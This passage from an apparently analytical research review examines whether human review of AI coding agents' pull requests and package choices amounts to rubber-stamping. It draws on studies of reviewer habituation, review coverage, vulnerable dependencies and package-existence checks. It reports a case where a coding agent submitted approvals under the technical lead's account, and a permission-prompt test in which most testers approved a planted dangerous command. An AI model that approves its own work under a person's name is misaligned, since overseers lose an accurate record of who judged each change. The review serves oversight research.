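Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they say yes (bias). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people who receive advice from an AI, and compares how often they accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. The usual measure of sensitivity converts both rates to z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. Ingrid scores 1.53 and Omar 0.41.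 On the matching measure of bias, Omar leans toward approval more than three times as strongly as Ingrid.

People can become more likely to accept advice without getting better at telling whether it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. These participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Participants did not get better at spotting wrong advice. Something similar could happen to a reviewer who sees that an agent's own tests and a second AI's comments both support a change.

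### Trust, delegation and overload

Suppose an agent's repair calls `isoparse` from dateutil, a package the reviewer has used for years. She approves it in twenty seconds. That looks careless in the record, but she would have stopped if the agent had called the wrong function, so her approval depended on the change. Another reviewer leaves a repair that uses an obscure date package waiting for three days, then approves it without opening the diff. In the record, that wait looks like careful thought.

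The dateutil expert's trust is justified because it depends on the change in front of her, whereas general trust in an agent applies to any change it makes. If 99 of the agent's last 100 changes were sound, approving the next one unread might be a sensible use of time, but a reviewer who worked this way would have approved the unsound one too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly describes people who accept everything from an accurate system as merely complying with it, even though they will get good results. Accepting everything is still rubber-stamping by the definition above, even when it is reasonable, and the quality of what gets through then depends entirely on the agent.

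A reviewer who approves the date package because a colleague has tested it is delegating. She does not judge the package herself, but the team's decision may still be a good one. To find out, researchers would have to measure the whole process, and they can't do that from a record that names only the approver.

Overload may cause rubber-stamping. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort the claims in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from them by hand. A common account was that agents produce more code than people can review, so reviewers skim it, and tired reviewers start to approve anything. These are opinions rather than measurements. An overloaded reviewer could also leave pull requests waiting or reject them unread, so a heavy workload alone is not evidence of rubber-stamping.

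Researchers have looked for rubber-stamping in ordinary code review by counting reviews with little or no written feedback. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) summarizes studies in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments, 18% had only a remark such as "looks good to me", and 14% of reviews were shallow. Some of those changes probably needed no more feedback. The figures suggest that reviews without comments are common whoever wrote the code, so a study of agents' pull requests needs to compare them with people's.

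### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked in *Habituation at the Gate* whether individual reviewers become more lenient as they see more of agents' work. They studied the 400 people in AIDev's popular repositories who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, with a median of 17 each.

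The researchers sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the earlier half with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change. This shift is very unlikely to be due to chance.

They also divided the reviews into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how much experience the reviewer had with agents at the time:

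| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The third row is the remainder after the first two. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, and the number of words in them fell from 18.6 to 13.5 per review. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones.

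The 14.5-point rise across the deciles may be larger than the change in individual reviewers. If the researchers grouped reviews by their position in each person's sequence, the last decile contains only people who did many reviews, and those people may have approved more from the start. The 6.7-point rise between halves is the safer figure because it compares each person with themselves.

GitHub lets a reviewer comment without approving or rejecting, and most of these reviews were such comments, so an approval rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. A reviewer can also review the same pull request several times. If she comments twice before approving each one, her approval rate is 33%, and if she comments only once, it is 50%, although she approves every pull request in both cases. Some of the reported rise could therefore come from shorter discussions, which might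 be shorter because the agent's first attempt was better or because the reviewer was less demanding.

### Habituation and its rivals

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserve more trust. They may have had a growing backlog and taken longer to reach what was usually an approval. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favor habituation, mostly because of the comments.

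Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most (correlation −0.556). Yu and colleagues argue that someone with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. That is doubtful, because a good reason to trust the agent is also a good reason to check it less. They concede that some reduction in effort may be rational.

This argument also has a statistical problem, because an approval naturally carries fewer comments than a review whose purpose is to comment. A higher approval rate could by itself account for much of the fall in comments. For example, if approvals always averaged 0.2 inline comments and other reviews 1.3 (both invented figures), a rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews would lower the overall average from 0.99 comments to 0.83, even if reviewers wrote both kinds as before. The same effect would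 produce part of the reported correlation. A better test would compare the average number of comments on early approvals with the average on later ones.

The longer waits are also inconclusive, because the data from Yu and colleagues cover only the total of queue time and reading time. They suggest that queue time rose and reading time fell, but reading time could also have risen or stayed the same.

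The median size of agents' pull requests barely changed over the period, which suggests that the work did not get smaller, although size is an imperfect measure of how hard a change is to review. To separate the effect of experience from that of time, the researchers fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers. On average, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But a person's review count and the date always increase together, and a typical reviewer's 17 reviews provide little data for separating their effects.

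Even if experience leads reviewers to approve more changes, they may not have lowered their standards. Many people who review an agent's work also gave it the task. With practice they may write clearer instructions and learn which jobs the agent does well, so more of its changes would deserve approval.

The researchers also compared reviews of agents' pull requests with reviews of people's in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests 30.7% of the time and people's 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. This is fairly good evidence that reviewers had not become more lenient toward everyone. It is weaker evidence about why the two rates changed differently, because if people gave their routine work to agents, the pull requests they still wrote would have been harder to approve.

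Some of the 6,618 pull requests in Yu and colleagues' human group were probably not written by people. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests by bots or AI agents from AIDev's human sample, leaving 5,574. Those numbers add up to 6,618, so both teams very likely started with the same sample, and nearly one in six of its "human" pull requests was mislabeled. The earlier finding that people make almost ten manifest changes per pull request also relied on 6,618 human pull requests, so it has the same problem. Bots that update dependencies may account for some of those changes.

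Review comments may be declining whether or not AI is involved in writing the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied merged pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes without. The typical regular contributor was also submitting almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have spread their comments over more code rather than written fewer of them. Still, because the rate fell similarly in both groups, it is harder to attribute Yu and colleagues' result to something special about agents.

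The biggest gap is that Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. All four of the study's main agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, Ingrid would have approved more of it too. The study shows that experienced reviewers approved a larger share of the time and wrote less, but not whether they let more unsound changes through.

### Who looks at an agent's pull request

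The habituation study includes only reviews that took place. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of all 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. Only AI agents reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

These figures suggest that reviewers mostly ignore agents' work, but people's work gets little more attention. In repositories with pull requests from both, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

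People took part in reviewing agent pull requests almost twice as often in these shared repositories as in the whole collection. Subtracting the shared repositories leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, and people took part in reviewing only 10.2% of those. The low overall rate therefore has a lot to do with the kind of repository. In some repositories, one person may give the agent tasks and merge the results without writing anything down.

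Duma and colleagues could not see reviews that left no comment, so they counted those pull requests as unreviewed. The 61.4% they counted this way may include both the dateutil expert's quick approval and the approval that took three days but involved no reading. Telling these cases apart is essential to studying rubber-stamping. The figure also covers pull requests that nobody merged, so it is not the share of agents' code that entered projects unseen.

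People behave differently when they review an agent's work. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% for people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues classed 65.5% of the comments on agents' pull requests as human review, compared with 93.6% for people's. That category includes remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me", so it overstates how much evaluation took place. An instruction can also contain a judgment, such as "Use dateutil instead", which is what a knowledgeable reviewer should say about the date package.

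Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more effort into AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code, but they are hard to reconcile with reviewers approving everything at first sight.

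### More review, but less of it independent

Agarwal and colleagues also measured review activity and found a trend that seems to contradict the habituation study. They collected the full histories of 2,860 repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests.

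The paper presents this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both could be right. The AIDev data end in July 2025, about when the decline in unreviewed merges began. The studies also measure different things. A project that starts reviewing every agent pull request will have fewer unreviewed merges even if the reviews are superficial.

The decline is still evidence against the idea that people trust agents more and more until they stop reviewing their work. Projects also seem to have been selective about what they left unreviewed. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, the rate of unreviewed merges for agents' work was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for restructuring and 25% for bug fixes. Agents often add testing packages, which can be malicious too, so skipping review of test changes is less safe than it may seem.

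Agarwal and colleagues then asked who did the reviewing. These are averages across projects for merged pull requests over the whole period, which is why more of them are unreviewed than in the latest month:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
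| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How often agents' pull requests get independent review depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who gave the agent its task, someone else took part in reviewing 25.4% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the author is the agent, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

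It matters whether the developer or the agent chose a new package. If the developer told the agent to use an obscure date package, she is unlikely to question it in the review, and nobody else may look at it. If the agent chose it, she can judge the choice independently, but she may know nothing about date packages. In 40.1% of cases she would also have been the only person in the discussion, with no second reviewer who might have remembered dateutil.

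### What one recorded approval can contain

All of these studies assume that an approval from a person's account is that person's approval, which is no longer safe to assume. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a three-engineer London company that builds credit analysis software. The company was preparing for an audit of its security practices and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved every change.

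From October 3 to 16, 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main version of its product, not counting automatic dependency updates. Every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji.

Manji had made some of the decisions on those 71 changes and had an agent submit those decisions, but had left others to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried signs that an agent had helped to write it, so an agent may have written, judged and approved some of these changes under the names of two people.

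The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but one of the engineers also relied on agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. That engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. A single recorded approval could therefore cover both an agent's reading of the diff and the engineer's own check and decision.

As Manji points out, someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews helped them find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. If the reviewing agent doesn't check whether the project already has a date parser, the engineer has little reason to check either.

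The same engineer reported that approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort", which is reasonable when the diff hasn't changed. The engineer also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a related problem. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and an agent workflow or a person using Manji's account merged them before anyone had met the condition. If a reviewer approves a change with the comment "fine, but check whether dateutil can do this", it might likewise be merged before anyone checks.

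Both engineers said that their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them reran a test that had passed in the automatic checks, and it failed three times out of five. For a new package, almost everything a reviewer needs to know is outside the diff, so reviewing only the diff will probably add little.

Manji studied one small company over a few weeks, managed both engineers who answered the questions, and also directed the agents. The 27% is not an estimate of how common the practice is elsewhere. But this one real case shows that a human account does not guarantee a human decision, so approval counts from 2026 may need to be read more cautiously than those from early 2025. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has also been able to submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires, though those approvals appear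 under its own name.

### A test with planted mistakes

To measure how well reviewers tell sound changes from unsound ones, researchers need some changes they know are unsound, and they can plant these themselves. The closest published example concerns commands rather than pull requests. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

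That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. So Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers, and replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

The testers therefore approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say how often they approved harmless ones. If they approved those as often as ordinary users approve requests in general, their discrimination was about 11 points, closer to Omar's than to Ingrid's.

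About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, and unlike in Yu and colleagues' study, the quality of what people approved cannot explain it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

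The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support a new default setting, in which a program, rather than the user, checks commands, so it had an interest in showing that people check them badly. In the same article, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those users may have wanted something different, but they were not approving by reflex.

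An agent may ask for permission to install a new package, as one of dozens of similar requests, or propose it in a plan with reasons. The difference between 3% and 39% suggests that people would question the package more often in a plan, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### How far the fourth premise holds

People can approve things without judging them, and the planted commands are the best evidence that they often do. The evidence from pull requests is much less clear. In early 2025, experienced reviewers approved a growing share of what they reviewed, possibly for good reasons. In later data, projects reviewed more of their agents' work, but much of that review involved only the person who gave the agent its task.

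None of these studies isolates pull requests that add a package, let alone one the reviewer does not know. Reviewers might treat a new package like any other line in the diff, or it might be what makes them stop. Many practitioners in the earlier survey said they would block an AI-written change that they could not fully verify, which suggests that an unfamiliar package would make them stop, but they may not act as they say.

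The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. It also omits a case that seems common, judging by the records, in which only the agent considers the package. An unfamiliar package would then get through without any reviewer trying to judge it, and a more knowledgeable reviewer would help only if somebody asked her to look.

AIDev alone may be too small to settle the question. Twist and Zhang found only 345 pull requests in which an agent added a package to a manifest. If people took part in reviewing 15.9% of them, as in the whole collection, that leaves about 55 to study, and in many of those the reviewer would already have known the package. The experiment suggested earlier for the third premise would be more practical. If it included both sound and unsound packages, researchers could also compare the approval rates for each kind between people who know a package and people who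 don't.

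## Whether poor package choices get past review

Review records contain little evidence about new packages because agents rarely add them. Researchers can also count poor choices and track what happens to them. Versions with publicly known vulnerabilities are the easiest poor choices to count, so most of the evidence concerns them.

Whether reviewers knew the packages matters only if the poor choices in merged code result from what reviewers approve, rather than from what agents propose.

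### Known-vulnerable versions

Singla and colleagues collected every package version that agents and people introduced in AIDev's popular repositories, whether by adding a package or updating one. They then checked each version against a vulnerability database for problems that were public before the pull request opened.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions introduced | 37,574 | 40,110 |
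| Known to be vulnerable at the time | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, safer version already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, repair needs only a bug-fix release | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Of these, repair needs a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |

Agents chose a vulnerable package version about 1 time in 41, and people about 1 time in 61. In most cases where an agent chose a vulnerable version, a safer one was already available.

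The last row may matter more to a project than the difference in rates. A major upgrade changes the first number of a version, for example from 1.4 to 2.0, and by convention it warns that existing code may stop working. Agents' vulnerable versions needed one almost three times as often. They seem to have picked releases from older generations of a package, perhaps because the models had learned from code written for those. (Some of the upgrades must have come out after the pull request, because the paper lists an upgrade for 879 of the 924 versions but says that a safer one existed at the time for only about 800.)

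The paper also sorts the vulnerabilities by severity. One version can have several vulnerabilities, and the agents' 924 versions had 2,418 in total, compared with 1,309 for people's 659. Critical vulnerabilities were about equally common in both groups, at 7.7 per thousand versions introduced by agents and 7.6 per thousand introduced by people, so the agents' excess was in the less severe categories.

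### How the net figures arise

Singla and colleagues also counted the changes that fixed a vulnerability, by removing or updating a vulnerable version, and subtracted the changes that introduced one:

agents: 826 − 924 = −98

people: 1,975 − 659 = +1,316

The difference of 1,414 between the two results comes mostly from people fixing more vulnerable versions than agents do, which accounts for 1,149 of it (81%). The other 265 comes from agents introducing more of them. The results therefore don't simply show that agents make projects less safe while people make them safer.

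The number of vulnerabilities someone fixes depends heavily on their task. An agent told to repair date parsing has no reason to upgrade an unrelated encryption package, while a maintainer spending an afternoon on security updates might fix a dozen vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the agents and the people were doing similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context.

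The mislabeled pull requests that Duma and colleagues found in AIDev's human sample could distort the comparison further. In *Who Said CVE?* (2026), a study of pull requests that mention vulnerability identifiers in the same repositories, the two most frequent bots were Dependabot and Renovate, which both update dependencies. In the extreme case where each of the 1,044 mislabeled pull requests fixed one vulnerable version and introduced none, removing them would lower the human result from +1,316 to +272.

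The result also depends on the unit counted. The net figures count changes to manifests, though the paper sometimes calls these changes vulnerabilities. Adding up the individual vulnerabilities in its severity tables gives −979 for agents and +1,245 for people, which makes the agents look much worse.

The difference in rates, 2.46% against 1.64%, is better evidence about agents than the net figures because it doesn't depend on how many fixes anyone made. But one pull request that sets up a new project from an outdated template could skew it by adding dozens of vulnerable versions, and the paper doesn't report how many pull requests the 924 came from.

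More importantly for the fifth premise, the study does not separate merged changes from proposed ones. It counts a vulnerable version that a reviewer rejected within minutes the same as one that went into the product. The figures therefore measure what agents propose, and reviewers could be stopping nearly all of the vulnerable versions or none of them.

### Merge rates for new packages

Twist and Zhang found that, across the four languages they studied, projects merged 72.5% of all agent pull requests but only 57.4% of those that added a package. The lower rate may mean that reviewers are more careful about new packages.

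| Language | All pull requests | Those importing any library | Those adding a package |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 59.2% | 53.3% | 66.7% (6 of 9) |
| Python | 76.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% (131 of 200) |
| Go | 82.7% | 72.1% | 31.2% (5 of 16) |
| C# | 57.8% | 51.8% | 46.7% (56 of 120) |
| All four | 72.5% | 60.2% | 57.4% (198 of 345) |

The drop in Go is large, but it is based on just 16 pull requests, and the Go average of 82.7% mostly reflects how one project treats its agent's work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* reports that a single repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. That repository must be a Go project, because no other language in Twist and Zhang's table has that many pull requests, and neither do the languages they left out combined.

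Part of the overall gap comes from the mix of languages, because most package additions were in Python and C#, while more than a third of all pull requests were in Go. If the 345 pull requests had merged at the average rates for their languages, about 240 of them (69.6%) would have merged. The mix therefore explains about 3 of the 15 points.

Most of the remaining difference in merge rates disappears when the comparison is with pull requests that import any library. At those rates, projects would have merged about 208 of the 345 pull requests, only ten more than they did. In Python, which has the most cases, the two rates are almost identical. Most of the imports in the comparison group were from the standard library or from packages the project probably already had. Projects seem less likely to merge changes that import something, whether or not the package is new, possibly because such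 changes tend to be larger.

So the merge rates give little reason to think that reviewers examine new packages more closely, but they don't rule it out. Some of the unmerged pull requests were still open, and reviewers who rejected others may have objected to something other than the new package.

### Whether reviewers stop security flaws

Reviewers treat some of the agents' work with more caution. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* identified 1,293 agent pull requests whose main purpose was security, such as repairing a vulnerability or strengthening a login check. Projects merged 61.5% of those that were closed, compared with 77.3% of other agent pull requests. The security pull requests took a median of almost four hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for the others, and received more than twice as many comments.

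Most of the difference in merge rates came from size, though. The researchers used the length of the description as a rough measure and divided the pull requests into three groups:

| Length of description | Security, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

In the first two groups, projects merged security pull requests slightly more often than others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Three-quarters of the security pull requests were in the last group, where projects merge a smaller share of all pull requests. Within that group, the merge rate was still about 7 percentage points lower for security pull requests than for others, so reviewers may be somewhat stricter about large security changes.

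The study also compared agents with people in the same repositories. Projects merged 79.2% of people's security pull requests and 83.5% of their other ones, a much smaller gap than for agents. The researchers conclude that reviewers are especially wary of security changes by agents, but they did not group the human pull requests by size, so larger changes by agents could also explain the wider gap.

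The agents' security pull requests included 113 that updated dependencies. Projects merged 65.7% of these, compared with 53.9% of vulnerability repairs. The dependency updates were mostly new versions of packages the project already used, so they are poor evidence of how reviewers treat a package nobody on the team has seen.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closest to measuring how well reviewers tell flawed changes from sound ones. They selected 675 security-related pull requests by agents, also from AIDev, and ran a scanner called Semgrep on each project's code before and after the change. The scanner raised new alerts for 104 of them. The paper gives the results for each agent separately, and adding them up produces this table, which leaves out pull requests that were still open:

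| | Merged | Rejected | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security alert | 51 | 29 | 63.8% |
| No new alert | 303 | 190 | 61.5% |

Projects merged flagged changes about as often as the others. If an alert meant that a change was unsound, the reviews' discrimination between sound and unsound changes would be about −2 percentage points, or practically none.

The result is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems. Scanners raise many false alarms, so a reviewer who correctly ignored them would appear to have missed real problems. Reviewers may also have caught the worst cases, since the pull request with the most alerts, 109, was among those rejected. The pattern also differs by agent. Projects merged almost all of Codex's closed pull requests, whether or not they had an alert, but they merged 46% of Copilot's with an alert and 52% of those without. Some of the merged changes may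 have had no review.

Two other studies are consistent with this but add little evidence. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests that attracted no discussion, and found that their effect on vulnerabilities made no difference to whether projects accepted them. But 98.5% of them left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, so it could have mattered in only a few cases. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), a scanner found at least one security problem in 49 of 322 merged pull requests. This confirms that code a scanner would flag gets merged, but a scan of merged changes can't show how much of such code reviewers stopped.

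All of these scans looked at code written in the project, which reviewers can see in the diff. A new package's code does not appear there, so if reviewers rarely stop flaws in the project's own code, they are unlikely to do better with flaws in a package.

### After the merge

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied only code that projects had accepted. They followed 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, tracked every added line until a later change altered or removed it, and classified the purpose of that change.

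Overall, later changes replaced agents' lines at about the same rate as people's (an estimated 1.11 times the human rate, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, altered agents' lines at 1.49 times the human rate (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Xia and Miller also ran a dependency scanner on the changed files before and after each commit. Per line changed in a dependency file, agents introduced 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities as people did, and 1.15 times as many serious ones. Both differences are small but statistically significant. This is the best available evidence that agents' merged changes contain more poor versions than people's.

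Singla and colleagues' rates for proposed changes imply a ratio of about 1.5. The difference between this ratio and 1.1 may not mean that review stopped many of the agents' poor choices, because the two studies use different measures. One counts vulnerable versions per version introduced, while the other counts vulnerabilities per changed line. They also cover different repositories, and Xia and Miller's period ends ten months later, when agents may have been choosing better versions.

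The finding on corrections is less secure than the finding on dependencies. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reran five published study designs, including Xia and Miller's, on 215 repositories from AIDev. It too found no significant overall difference within repositories, but its results on whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how later changes were classified. Keyword rules matched human judgments poorly, while language models matched them about as well as one person's judgments match another's. Xia and Miller had used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported very high agreement with one author's labels for 100 commits. The dependency figures don't rely on this classification.

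Finally, Xia and Miller asked why agents' code fared worse in some projects than in others. For each of 177 projects, they calculated how fast agents' lines changed relative to people's, which they call the agentic maintenance burden. Of the six project characteristics they tested, only the share of merged pull requests that had received no review was significant. The estimated burden for a project that reviewed nothing would be 1.75 times that of a project that reviewed everything, or about 6% higher for every 10 percentage points added to the unreviewed share.

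This looks like weak evidence that review protects projects from poor choices by agents. The confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so it barely excludes no effect. Xia and Miller chose the six characteristics after exploring the data, which makes a borderline result easier to find. Together, the characteristics explain only 6% of the variation between projects. The burden also includes every later change to a line, even changes that add a feature.

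The paper describes the finding as part of a pattern in which weaker safeguards go with a higher burden. But its estimate for testing does not fit that pattern. Projects that changed test files more often had a higher burden, although that result was not significant.

If the association is real, it counts slightly against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamped reviews would offer no protection, so skipping them would make no difference.

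### Twice the output without more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

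Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

If human review had been stopping many serious mistakes, this decline should have let more of them through. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That interpretation is reasonable, and the results make the most alarming version of the fifth premise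 less likely.

In the paper, AI-authored pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, after adjusting for author, month and size. This means developers used AI less often for changes that undo earlier work. The paper doesn't directly measure how much of the AI's work developers later undid, so the result doesn't show that they undid less of it.

He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects and maintenance problems. Pull requests grew so much that the share reverted could fall even as the number of reverts rose. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times.

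### Why reverts may miss a poor package

Suppose the company's agent adds the obscure date package although the project already has dateutil. The package works, so nobody has a reason to undo the change. Later, developers have to learn two date parsers and keep both up to date.

Reverting also becomes less practical over time. After six months, twenty other files might use the package, and undoing the original pull request would break all of them. Someone who wanted to remove the package would have to rewrite those files, and would probably record the change as restructuring. If a vulnerability were found, developers would usually install a newer version, which looks like routine maintenance.

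Even a real bug might not lead to a revert. If the package swaps the day and the month in some dates, a customer may notice weeks later, and a developer may fix only the line that handles that customer's dates. Somebody has to trace the problem to the package, and a team that couldn't judge the package during review may not be much better able to judge it afterward. A malicious package may do its harm during installation, before anyone could revert it.

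Most poor package choices would be hard to detect in a company's monthly statistics, because few pull requests add a package. In the Python and C# projects that Twist and Zhang studied, about 3.5% of agents' pull requests did. If developers reverted 4% of those pull requests and 2% of all others, the overall rate would be 2.07%, which is too close to 2% to stand out.

A better measure would be how many added packages a project removes or replaces within a year, and how many do the same job as a package it already had. Researchers could then compare packages that agents added with packages that people added.

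### What unfamiliarity adds

None of these studies recorded whether a reviewer knew the package. The higher rate of vulnerable versions describes what agents propose, and the scanner results describe how projects handle flaws in code. Measuring both more accurately would not show whether a more knowledgeable reviewer would have decided differently.

Known vulnerabilities may also be a poor test of this, because experience with a package does little to help a reviewer judge whether one release is safe, as with xz-utils. Experience might still help indirectly. If an agent asked for version 1 of a package that a reviewer knows has reached version 4, she would probably ask why, while someone new to the package would see only a plausible version number. Agents' choices required many major upgrades, which suggests that such cases are fairly common.

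Singla and colleagues have put their data online, so a first test would take fairly little work. Researchers could look up which of the 924 vulnerable versions were merged, and compare the merge rate with that for safe versions in similar pull requests. They could then search the reviewers' earlier public code for the same packages. If familiarity matters, reviewers who had used a package should reject its vulnerable versions more often than other reviewers, without rejecting more of the safe ones.

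A reviewer's familiarity with the project and its alternatives should matter more when a package is needless, but no database lists which packages were needless. Someone would have to judge each case by hand, preferably without knowing whether an agent or a person chose the package.

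## Automatic checks that do not rely on the reviewer's knowledge

In Singla and colleagues' study, agents introduced 924 vulnerable package versions, each of which already had a public vulnerability record when the pull request opened. A program could have flagged every one, whether or not the reviewer knew the package.

When an agent proposes adding a package, programs can check whether the package and the requested version exist, whether that version has a known vulnerability, whether it is current, and who published it.

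### Whether the package exists

The simplest check looks up each package name in the registry. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) adds this check to two coding agents. The tool, also called YUL, reads each change to a manifest before the agent saves it and blocks the change if a package does not exist. In one test, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the edit.

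A lookup protects users only where it runs, so one inside a coding agent does not help someone who copies an installation command from a chat window. Other researchers have therefore tried to stop models from generating names of packages that do not exist.

One approach is to restrict which package names the model can write. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible token a score that determines how likely it is to come next. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes those scores while the model writes a package name, ruling out any token that cannot lead to a name on a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. If the list contained only `pandas` and `pytest`, a model that had written `p` could only complete one of those two names. The tool does this only after the words `pip install` in a block of code, because elsewhere it would garble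 ordinary text.

In tests, five small open models invented 3.3% to 8.4% of package names without the tool and none with it. Answers took 7% to 28% longer with the tool, which added at most about 0.6 seconds. The tool also has to convert the list into a form it can search quickly, which takes about four seconds and can be done in advance.

PackMonitor's rate of invented names is zero by design, because a name that is not on its list cannot appear. But when a model starts to write an invented name, PackMonitor can steer it toward a registered name that begins the same way, and the paper does not measure how often that package suits the task. An unsuitable real package could be worse than an invented one, because it installs without an error.

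The models' scores on a standard coding test did not change, but that test covers short functions rather than installation commands, so the tool would not have intervened. The researchers did not test manifests or coding agents. Only whoever runs the model can change its token scores, so a team that uses a commercial model would need the provider to make the change.

### Changing the model

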